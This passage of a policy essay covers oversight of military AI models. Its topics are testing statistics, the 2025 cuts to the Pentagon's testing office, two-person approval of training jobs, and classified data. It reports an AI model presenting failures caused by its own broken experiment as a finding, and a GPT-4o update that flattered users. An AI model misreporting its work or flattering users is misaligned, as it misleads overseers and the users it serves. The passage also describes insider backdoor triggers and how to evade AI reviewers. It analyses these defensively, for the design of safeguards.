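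A new drone model could probably use the pathway, so requiring the Director's approval before its release would take a new law reversing what Congress did in 2025.

### Testing behavior without seeing the training

Operational testers see what a model does but usually not how it was trained. They might well notice that analysts keep flagging white pickups near a market town, but they would probably miss a fault that appears only when an image contains a signal chosen by an insider.

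The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems from the Pentagon's developmental testers says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components," because a small change in the input can change a model's output, and the output depends in complicated ways on the training data. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing field trials with formal methods, which prove limited facts about a system mathematically. This first edition leaves problems specific to generative AI to later editions, so it gives the drone force little help with the language model used to recommend whether to engage.

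By law, the Director can advise on developmental testing but have no other responsibility for it, which makes early involvement difficult. The office that issued the guidebook is better placed to watch the training, but it lacks the Director's legal independence. It sat under the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for the board that can waive testing rules. The Director's right to see records could partly solve this problem, because staff could read the signed manifest and provenance record for each training job without running any developmental tests themselves.

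Courtney notes that the Director's 2024 manual on AI requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Courtney also found that each service decides how many trials count as enough evidence. A required approval would need an agreed number of trials, because without one any refusal could be disputed over sample size.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

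As with nuclear software, 300 trials without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A detector that labels 10,000 vehicles a day could pass this test and still mislabel nearly 100 of them. If the testers see one failure, they need about 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but field trials often are not. Suppose the 300 images come from ten flights, with 30 images from each. Images from one flight share the same weather, light and terrain, and in the worst case the detector gets all 30 right or all 30 wrong. The testers then have only ten independent trials. Since 0.74¹⁰ is also about 0.049, ten flights without an error would show only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent.

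The result also applies only to the situations that the testers sampled. If a tenth of the force's vehicles appear at dusk and the testers flew only by day, the detector could be wrong about every vehicle at dusk. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9 percent,

even though it passed every trial. A good test plan would include dusk flights, but the testers have to know which conditions matter before they can plan for them.

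### Weekly models and small programs

If a test unit can fly 20 independent trials a day, 300 trials take 15 days of flying, plus the time to plan them and analyze the results. A force that retrains its detector every week would have replaced the tested version twice by then. If the testers find a fault and the engineer retrains the model to fix it, the trials must start over with the new model. Courtney reports that another approval, the authorization of software for Air Force networks, routinely takes three to six months. The January 2026 strategy sets a target of 30 days for new models.

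The Director's oversight is also limited to programs above certain cost thresholds and any others that the Director or the secretary designates as major, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. A fine-tuning job that costs a few hundred dollars would never reach a threshold by itself, although it could change what every drone in the force reports. The Director could designate the drone program as major, but would then need staff to oversee it.

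The testers could keep up with weekly model updates by testing one version thoroughly in the field, then co-signing a plan that lets engineers do routine retraining without a second approver. Any change outside the plan would require another field test. Between field tests, the testers would check raw data from operations, much as the 2025 law lets the Director do.

### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Director's office. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he claimed that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that the office's plan to oversee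 tests of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project, had at least partly triggered the decision.

The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Accounts of its earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 82 civilians. A breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89.

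| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or been canceled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. With 45 positions, the office still had nearly four programs for every civilian, including administrators. It also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

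Hegseth's order also ended the office's contractor support. One contractor, the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the Pentagon's test data, and the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months. The staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with such a fault.

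Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging." Former senior defense officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* acknowledged that the Pentagon might field weapons faster but said it risked losing independent oversight.

Congress responded in December 2025 with a law requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The same law exempted new software programs from initial operational testing. Congress also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, but the Pentagon had not delivered it by May 2026. By the end of July, the Pentagon had removed the Director's unclassified annual reports from the public website because it feared that adversaries would use AI to exploit them, according to 24 Канал's *Пентагон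 закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї*. POGO has since posted copies. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports.

### Testers who could only advise

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when testers have concerns but no power to act on them. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

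OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. The release process had no specific test for flattery, and OpenAI sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and realized by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over bad behavior even when the only evidence is testers' judgment.

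This is weaker evidence for a veto than it first appears. The testers had complained about tone and style, but none had explicitly flagged flattery, so a veto would have helped only if they had been willing to use it on a vague feeling. OpenAI also does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

ChatGPT's huge number of users helped expose the fault within days. A drone force with a few dozen analysts might take months to notice that a model had begun agreeing with them too readily, so it has more to gain from hearing its testers' doubts before release.

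### Veto, delay or published dissent

If the testers had a veto, no model would go into use until they signed. Hegseth's objection to approvers who can block a decision without bearing its consequences would apply in full. The 2025 cuts also show that an administration that dislikes a veto can shrink the office that holds it. The rule would therefore have to say what happens when the testers fail to answer in time. Treating silence as refusal would let an understaffed office stop every release, while treating it as approval would make cutting the staff a way to get models approved.

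A milder rule would let an objection delay a release for, say, ten days while the engineer and the testers investigated, after which the commander could override it in writing. Delaying an update that would halve the detector's 100 daily mistakes would cause 500 extra mistakes over those ten days. A bad update that doubled the mistakes and ran for ten days before anyone noticed would cause 1,000 extra. If the investigation always identifies the bad updates, the delay is worthwhile as long as more than one objection in three is correct.

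Published dissent would let the testers make their objections known without delaying the model's use. The Director's reports to Congress already work this way. But the Pentagon was able to take decades of those reports off its website, and it would probably classify the faults of a targeting model. Only a few members of Congress and their staff would then see the objection, perhaps after the model had been in use for months.

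For most releases outside a signed plan, the drone force would do best to let testers delay the release and let a commander override them in writing. A veto is easier to justify for a model whose recommendations lead directly to strikes, because a commander who overrides a correct objection cannot undo the result. Under either arrangement, the testers would not learn how the engineer trained the model, so the force would still need two people to approve the training job.

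## Choosing two approvers who will not act as one

Two approvers who take orders from the same officer may protect a force little better than one approver would. The second approver adds less protection the more likely the two are to fail together.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone has bribed, threatened, deceived or persuaded a given approver into signing a bad change. If the two approvers' risks are independent, the chance that both will sign is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. If the risks are linked, the answer also depends on their correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the risks are independent and 1 when the approvers always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the general formula to pairs of AI models, but it holds for any two checkers with failure rates p₁ and p₂:

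p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.1, the chance that both approvers sign is

0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109, or about 0.11 percent.

That is 11 times the risk for independent approvers. A correlation of roughly 0.1 can arise even if only one pair in 1,000 has a commander who would pressure both members into signing. Halving each approver's own risk through better vetting would lower the joint risk to about 0.05 percent, while removing the shared influence would lower it to 0.01 percent. A force that already vets its people carefully may therefore gain more from changing how it pairs them than from vetting them further.

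### What two approvers can have in common

| What they share | How it could produce two bad signatures | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | One order or threat reaches both | Different chains of command |
| Employer | Their company wants the model accepted | No more than one approver from any company |
| Career interest | Both hope for promotion or a job from people who want the change | Separate promotion boards and limits on later employment |
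| Ideology | Both believe in a change that nobody authorized | Pairing people at random |
| Software | One faulty screen shows both of them the wrong file | Separate devices and tools |
| Adviser | Both rely on the same expert's summary | Separate notes, written before they confer |

The murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi shows how a shared grievance can turn two guards at once. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) recounts that two of her bodyguards conspired to kill her in October 1984. Both were Sikhs, and that June the government had moved against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. One was a long-standing guard and her personal favorite, and the other was new to the job. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she could not exclude one community and still call herself secular. A military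 force would have the same difficulty, because screening approvers for a shared ideology can easily turn into discrimination by religion or party and would burden many loyal people to exclude a few.

An attacker can also coerce two approvers who have no connection beyond their shared duty. In December 2004, robbers seized the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. The officials let in the robbers, who took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, compares this with the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. An employee there had told the robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault's combination, and the robbers threatened both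 guards.

In both robberies, the criminals knew in advance whom to threaten. A drone force could make this harder by keeping the names of a job's approvers secret until they have signed.

### Random pairing, rotation and separate careers

Software could pick the approvers at random. If two people in a pool of 20 are conspirators, a random draw pairs them once in 190 times, because 20 people can form 190 pairs. An engineer working with them who could choose the approvers would pick them every time. The draw has to come after the engineer submits the job, and the chosen pair has to stay with that job. Otherwise, the engineer could withdraw and resubmit it until the draw selected the conspirators.

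Random pairing is much less effective in a small pool. A force with only five qualified approvers has ten possible pairs, so two conspirators among them would be paired once in every ten draws on average. The force could borrow approvers from elsewhere, but they would still have to understand the work well enough to notice a bad change.

Rotating approvers, as NIST recommends, gives two people less time to collude or to start trusting each other's work too much. But an approver who leaves after six months takes away much of what they have learned about the model. Replacing the pool of approvers one member at a time would lose less of that knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

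Approvers should also depend on different people for their promotions. An Army officer who reviews an Air Force model has little to fear from an Air Force general. But the services compete for money and missions, so the officer might have other reasons to find fault with the model. Someone from an intelligence agency or a national laboratory might be less of a rival but know less about drones. The Air Force's three-year limit on hiring its nuclear software checkers addresses another career interest, the hope of a job with the developer.

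One nuclear rule excludes people from two-person teams because of what they know. The Department of Defense directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013, last changed in July 2022) bars anyone with access to secrets called Sigma 14 from joining a two-person team whose work could bring the team near a nuclear weapon. These secrets describe how someone might deliberately set off a nuclear weapon without authorization, including ways to bypass its safeguards. The services must also track the assignments of people with this access. The rule exists presumably because an ordinary partner might watch such a person defeat a safeguard and not recognize it.

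The nearest equivalent in a training pipeline is someone who knows which hidden faults the force's tests would miss. By the same logic, that person should not submit or approve training jobs. This rule would be hard to apply because the people who know most about hiding faults are also the best at finding them, and a force with five experts could hardly spare two. It might let the excluded experts examine finished models and advise the approvers while keeping them out of the quorum.

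### Civilian custody of the early bombs

Pairing a civilian with an officer is an old idea in nuclear policy. In 1946, Congress gave the manufacture and possession of nuclear weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Arms Control Association, many scientists opposed continued Army control, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, helped their case by refusing to give Congress classified information. The military could get weapons only if the president directed the commission to hand them over.

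The arrangement was meant to keep the armed forces from deciding on nuclear war alone. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) notes that David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, thought the military far too eager to use the bomb. But the early years hardly tested the arrangement, since in 1947 the country had fissile material for 13 bombs but no bomb ready to drop.

Civilians then lost custody of most bombs through a series of small decisions. In 1950 President Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies, without their nuclear cores, for training. In April 1951 he sent a few complete weapons to Guam without first consulting the commission. By 1956 President Eisenhower had agreed that all weapons would pass to the military automatically in an emergency, even one that commanders had declared themselves. Civilians held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs when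 Eisenhower took office in 1953, but by the time he left in 1961 the military held 90 percent of about 18,000.

The military wanted weapons it could use quickly, and the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons* called undivided custody necessary for "operational readiness." Divided custody also depended on bomb design. Civilians could keep the nuclear core of an early bomb while the military held the rest, but later designs sealed the two together. Wellerstein points out that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

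A drone force could divide control of a model in a similar way, with a civilian office holding the key that signs new weights and a military unit flying the drones. It would face familiar pressure from commanders, who would ask for a copy of the signing key at the front, first for exercises and then for emergencies. Each request might sound reasonable, so someone would have to track the combined effect of the exceptions, as a force must do with small changes to a model.

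Part of the civilian role remains, because the Energy and Defense departments still share responsibility for nuclear safety and security through a joint Nuclear Weapons Council and a yearly joint report to the president. This arrangement is meant to keep the department that wants a weapon in service from being the only judge of its safety. The United States has never had an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation, though many other safeguards also contributed to that record.

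### Two keys, two governments

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles under a stricter pairing of officers. The Royal Air Force operated the 60 missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). Each officer received orders through his own country's chain of command. The US government wanted to keep legal custody of its warheads, and the British government needed to show voters that it had a say over missiles on British soil.

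Neither side launched a missile without the other, but a fault in shared hardware could defeat the American veto, even though the two governments were about as independent as two approvers can be. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers corrected the fault in all the missiles, and Britain later learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles at the same time. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played," apparently to improve the system.

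The American veto also had few safeguards. The missiles had no electronic locks, only one American took part in a launch, and from May 1960 the warheads stayed on the missiles. Storing them separately would have added 24 to 57 hours to the launch time. A paper for the US secretary of state objected that if holding one key amounted to "exclusive custody," the British could claim it too. After inspecting similar arrangements elsewhere in NATO, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recommended electronic devices to strengthen American control.

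### The Chinese army's commissars

The Chinese Communist Party has paired military commanders with political commissars since 1929 to keep the army loyal to the party. In larger units, according to *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026), the two have equal rank, and a committee of about five or six decides major questions, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy. The commander then carries out the military decisions and the commissar the political ones. In an emergency, the commander may act alone and report to the committee afterwards.

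The army has stayed under party control, so the system has arguably done what the party wanted, but it has been a poorer check on misconduct. The Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* concludes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, probably lost trust in senior political officers because they failed to manage personnel well or correct long-standing bad habits. The party has since issued new rules of conduct for them.

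Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, thinks Western forces could adapt the idea, partly because most military decisions are not urgent. But he also raises the usual objections that one of the two may go along with a bad decision to keep the peace, and that each may feel less responsible for the result. The commissar also gives the commander's superior an opinion of the commander's performance, so the commander has a strong reason to defer.

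Neither of a model's approvers should therefore have a say in the other's appraisal. If one approver is a civilian whom the government picked mainly for loyalty, that person will probably catch an officer who departs from government policy but is less likely to object when the government itself wants a bad change.

The drone force could pair a civilian engineer with an officer from the drone command. Their careers would depend on different people, and they would notice different problems. But if the engineer reviews only the settings and the officer reviews only the choice of flights, each part of the job gets only one review. Both approvers would need to understand the whole job to detect each other's wrong acts, as the nuclear rule requires.

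### The superior above both approvers

Most pairs of approvers have a common superior who can order both to sign, replace one who refuses, or dismiss them both. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that this superior will force through a bad change, the chance that both approvers sign one is at least 0.1 percent, whichever subordinates are chosen, unless they can safely refuse.

In American nuclear policy, the common superior is the president, whose sole authority to order a launch began as a restraint on the military. Kos and Gibbons (2025) write that the military planned to use a third atomic bomb on August 19, 1945, until Truman forbade any further use without his explicit approval.

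The two-person rule applies to the people who carry out a launch order. In American missile silos, for example, a launch takes two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein, *Two-man rule*, 2018). The 2013 directive aims to prevent a deliberate launch except under war orders or "when directed by competent authority." The rule therefore stops a lone crew member from starting a war, but it doesn't protect against a president who orders one unwisely. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that some would call this the maximum of civilian control, though it still worries people.

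Approvers in a drone force, too, should carry out a superior's lawful orders. A superior who wants a change made secretly or illegally is harder to handle. A force can make such changes more difficult in several ways, but none fully prevents them.

The military could choose two approvers whose lowest shared superior is as senior as possible. If that superior is the drone commander, any of dozens of commanders could corrupt a pair. If it is the secretary, only one person could, and outsiders watch that person much more closely.

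A law could also require the government to tell the legislature before removing an approver. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has similar protection, but it did not prevent the staff cuts of 2025. A rule for approvers should therefore also cover reassignments, deep staff cuts and the suspension of a security clearance, which would stop an approver from working just as dismissal would.

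Legislators could not follow every change in a pool of 20 people who rotate regularly. Fixed terms would help, because legislators would need notice only when an approver left early, and those departures would stand out. Notice would mainly make it harder to replace an approver quietly. It would not block a removal, and a legislature that agreed with the government might ignore it.

Only the Thor arrangement had two approvers with no common superior. Allies that train a model together could copy this arrangement, with each government's approver holding a separate signing key. If only one country uses the model, giving a foreign government a veto would be hard to defend, and Hegseth objected even to a domestic company's influence over operations.

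### Can an AI system be the second approver?

An AI reviewer has no career or family that someone could threaten. It can read every file in a training job within minutes, at any hour, which would help a unit that needs a new model overnight. But if the training engineer can change the reviewer's instructions or updates, the engineer effectively controls both approvals. An insider with a copy of the reviewer could also privately test versions of a harmful change until one passed.

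AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors on the main test was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes the panel was worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

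Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. If two AI reviewers each missed 10 percent of bad training jobs and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss about 4.5 percent of the bad jobs, compared with 1 percent if they were independent.

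Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. In one comparison, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When the models' judgments were read another way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Each model's own error rate accounted for about half of the joint failures, so a force might do better to pick the most accurate reviewer available, whoever makes it.

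Other studies have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The rate was only about two percentage points higher when the same company had made both models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026).

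An AI reviewer might also favor training data or code prepared by its own model or a related one. The evidence for this is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than outside judges did, even when authorship was hidden. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found judges modestly lenient toward their own model family. But of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own work, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias either way. In *M-GATE* (2026), which covered translation, the bias was small and mostly confined to Google's judge. A force would therefore have to measure the bias of the specific reviewer it planned to use.

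The research group Epoch AI tested six newer models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The models also preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer that made this mistake when testing a retrained drone model could reject a good version because the test was broken.

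These studies mostly compare models with one another or measure one model's judgment. Before counting an AI system as one of the two approvers, the drone force would need to know how often the system and a human approver miss the same bad change. The force could find out by planting known faults in practice jobs and having people and the AI system review the jobs separately. Until it has those figures, it should let the AI system pause a suspicious job but still require two human signatures. It should also have both approvers record their own findings before they read the AI's report, because a mistake in that report could mislead them both.

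## Classified compartments and independent review

Two well-chosen approvers are of little use if secrecy rules keep one of them from seeing the training data. Suppose the drone force gets an infrared camera whose abilities are secret and fine-tunes its vehicle detector on the camera's images. Security officers want as few people as possible to see the images, because each extra person might leak them. But a reviewer from outside the program needs to see them to judge whether the engineer chose them fairly.

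### Who may admit a reviewer

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to how much a leak could harm national security. A leak of confidential information could cause damage, a leak of secret information serious damage, and a leak of top secret information exceptionally grave damage. A clearance lets someone see information up to a given level, but only if they need it for their work.

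A compartment is a body of classified information open only to people specifically admitted to it. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources and methods. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons and technology in special access programs, which have stricter security rules than their classification level normally requires. Only a few very senior officials, including the secretary of defense, can create one. The government keeps the existence of some of these programs secret, so an outside reviewer might not know there is a program to review.

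A reviewer with a top secret clearance still needs separate approval to enter a special access program. Someone already in the program usually nominates the candidate and explains the need, and an official designated for that program approves or refuses. The people whose work needs review can therefore have a lot of influence over who reviews it.

Officials also classify too much, which further shrinks the pool of possible reviewers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) cites a government notice that described frequent overclassification and high error rates among the hundreds of officials who can classify new information. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of an AI system for classification decisions. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's single reference for them.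 One wrong setting could then shut reviewers out of many datasets at once, so changes to the system should also need two approvals.

### Plans to train on classified data

Commercial models already run on classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, would deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September, Maven users had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok.

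Training a model on a secret document changes its weights, unlike supplying the document as input. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon plans to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information. The plan may be less settled, since *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes it as under discussion and notes that the news drew immediate criticism.

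Training on secret data must be done on computers approved for that data, which are scarce. Agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud and did not budget enough in past years to build facilities for the newest chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fine-tuning a small detector would need few of those chips, while retraining a large language model could occupy many for weeks.

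A company's engineers would need clearances and admission to each compartment before they could work with the data. OpenAI already has cleared engineers helping the Pentagon. The Pentagon does not appear to have published rules on whether such engineers could open the training data, copy the finished weights or use what they learned in a commercial product.

Outsiders can learn little from the released contracts. The Intercept sued to obtain more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Many of the pages were heavily redacted, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), and only one of the contracts covered work on a classified network.

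### Why the weights may be secret too

US classification rules also cover material that restates classified information or puts it into a new form. It is debatable whether a model's weights are a new form of the images or documents it was trained on, but a cautious security officer has good reason to treat them that way. Language models can memorize passages from their training data, which a user with the right prompts may be able to extract, and nobody can reliably show that a model's weights do not contain a particular secret.

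A vehicle detector is less likely to give away its training images because it produces only boxes and labels. But an enemy who stole its weights could test disguises against the copy until one worked. Its list of vehicle types might also reveal that the United States has photographed a launcher the enemy thought was hidden.

A model that learns from several compartments creates a bigger problem, because anyone who uses it might reach all of them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an Iraq analyst who could ask an AI assistant for the real names of American agents in Asia. Mixing compartments also makes reviewers very hard to find. Suppose a force has 40 qualified reviewers and each compartment admits a quarter of them, independently of the others. If a model learned from three compartments, the expected number of reviewers admitted to all three is

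40 × (1/4)³ ≈ 0.6.

One solution is to keep the secrets in a separate library that a language model searches when it answers a question. The system shows users only material from documents they may see, and the weights contain no secrets, so many more people can review them. Raymond's company prepares data for such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. This approach would suit the drone force's language model, although somebody would still have to check the library. The vehicle detector has to learn what trucks look like from images, so the approach would not suit it.

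### The A-12

The Navy's A-12, a stealth bomber meant to fly from aircraft carriers, is a well-documented case of independent reviewers reaching a restricted program very late. It was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988, with a ceiling price of $4.777 billion and a first flight due in June 1990.

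A Pentagon office of cost analysts routinely checked large contracts, but the A-12's classification kept them out until March 26, 1990, less than three months before the planned first flight. Within days their chief, Gary Christle, reported that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. His unfamiliarity with the program, which resulted from its secrecy, counted against him. Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, recalls that Navy officials found the analysis "compelling" but pointed out how recently Christle had seen the data. John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, likewise regarded Christle as "a new kid on the block" on the A-12 and relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors.

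On April 26, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was doing well. The Navy ordered six aircraft for $1.198 billion on May 31. The next day the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule, exceed the contract's cost ceiling and fall short of some specifications. Cheney ended the program in January 1991.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) describes several earlier warnings that were ignored by people who already had access, so secrecy does not explain why they ignored them.

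| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst estimated an overrun of up to $200 million | The program manager gave superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff put the program two years behind and $500 million over | Officials shelved the forecast |
| March 1990 | Christle estimated an overrun of $1 billion and a delay of a year | Betti accepted the Navy's assurances |
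| May 1990 | The contractors told the program manager that they would very likely exceed the ceiling | An admiral kept the news from the Navy's acquisition chief |

The Navy's own inquiry concluded that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems, but that people had not used them properly. It blamed the contractors for not reporting the expected overrun, the program manager for poor judgment, and two more senior officers for weak oversight or not passing on what they knew. The inspector general agreed, and also faulted Betti for not being skeptical enough.

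Both investigations treated secrecy as a lesser problem that still needed fixing. The inspector general's office recommended that the secretary address the oversight of special access programs, and the Navy inquiry called for closing any oversight gaps caused by security rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave secrecy more weight, listing it among four main causes. Officials working for Cheney and the Navy secretary could not examine the program, and staff passed on information orally instead of in writing.

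Abba worked for Christle and naturally sides with the analysts, but the official findings support most of his account. If the analysts had had access to the program from 1988, they would probably have spotted the overrun much earlier, and Betti could not have dismissed them as newcomers. They would still have needed a superior willing to act on bad news.

### Reviewing what outsiders may not see

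The Navy inquiry also recommended a pool of the Pentagon's best experts for special reviews. A force could keep ten such people cleared for every compartment, so they could join a project on its first day. Some might come from the intelligence agencies. Banerjee and Aarne would like teams from those agencies to test the security of AI companies. But one spy in the group could betray every program, which is what compartments are meant to prevent.

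The public would also find it hard to judge such a group's work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the Pentagon's inspector general examined the secrecy of the B-21 bomber, a spokesman said little because "the project and the evaluation are classified." An evaluation of how well the Pentagon inspects contractors on special access programs was also classified, and The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* offers only a redacted copy, released after a records request.

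Fewer people would need full access if most of the model stayed outside the compartment. Engineers can fine-tune a model by leaving its weights alone and training a small add-on. Suppose one block of the model is a square table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, *W*, or about 16.8 million numbers. The add-on consists of two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), and the model uses

*W* + *BA*.

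The add-on's thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as the original block. Many reviewers could study the base and use a hash to confirm that it had not changed, while a few cleared reviewers examined the add-on. But a small add-on can change a model's behavior a great deal, so reviewers who approve the base learn little about how the two behave together. Add-ons can also interfere with one another. Five add-ons can be switched on or off in 32 combinations, and testing every combination would require someone with access to all five compartments.

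An outside laboratory could instead write a test program and send it into the compartment, where the force would run it and release only the result. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, while a list of which of 100,000 labels changed could reveal up to 100,000 bits. The laboratory would have to trust that the force ran the program on the right model. Security staff would also need to inspect the program for hidden ways to leak data, and might tell the engineer what it tested. A bare "fail" is also easy to dismiss, as Christle's estimate was, because outsiders cannot explain what went wrong.

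### Proofs about hidden data

Cryptography lets a force make checkable claims about data it keeps secret. The force first publishes a commitment, a number that fixes the hidden data without revealing it. In a toy example, three vehicles have the labels 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means military. To commit to each label, the force picks a secret random number and calculates 2^label × 3^random, keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

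First vehicle, random number 2: 2 × 3² = 18.

Second vehicle, random number 3: 1 × 3³ = 27, which leaves 4.

Third vehicle, random number 5: 2 × 3⁵ = 486, which leaves 3.

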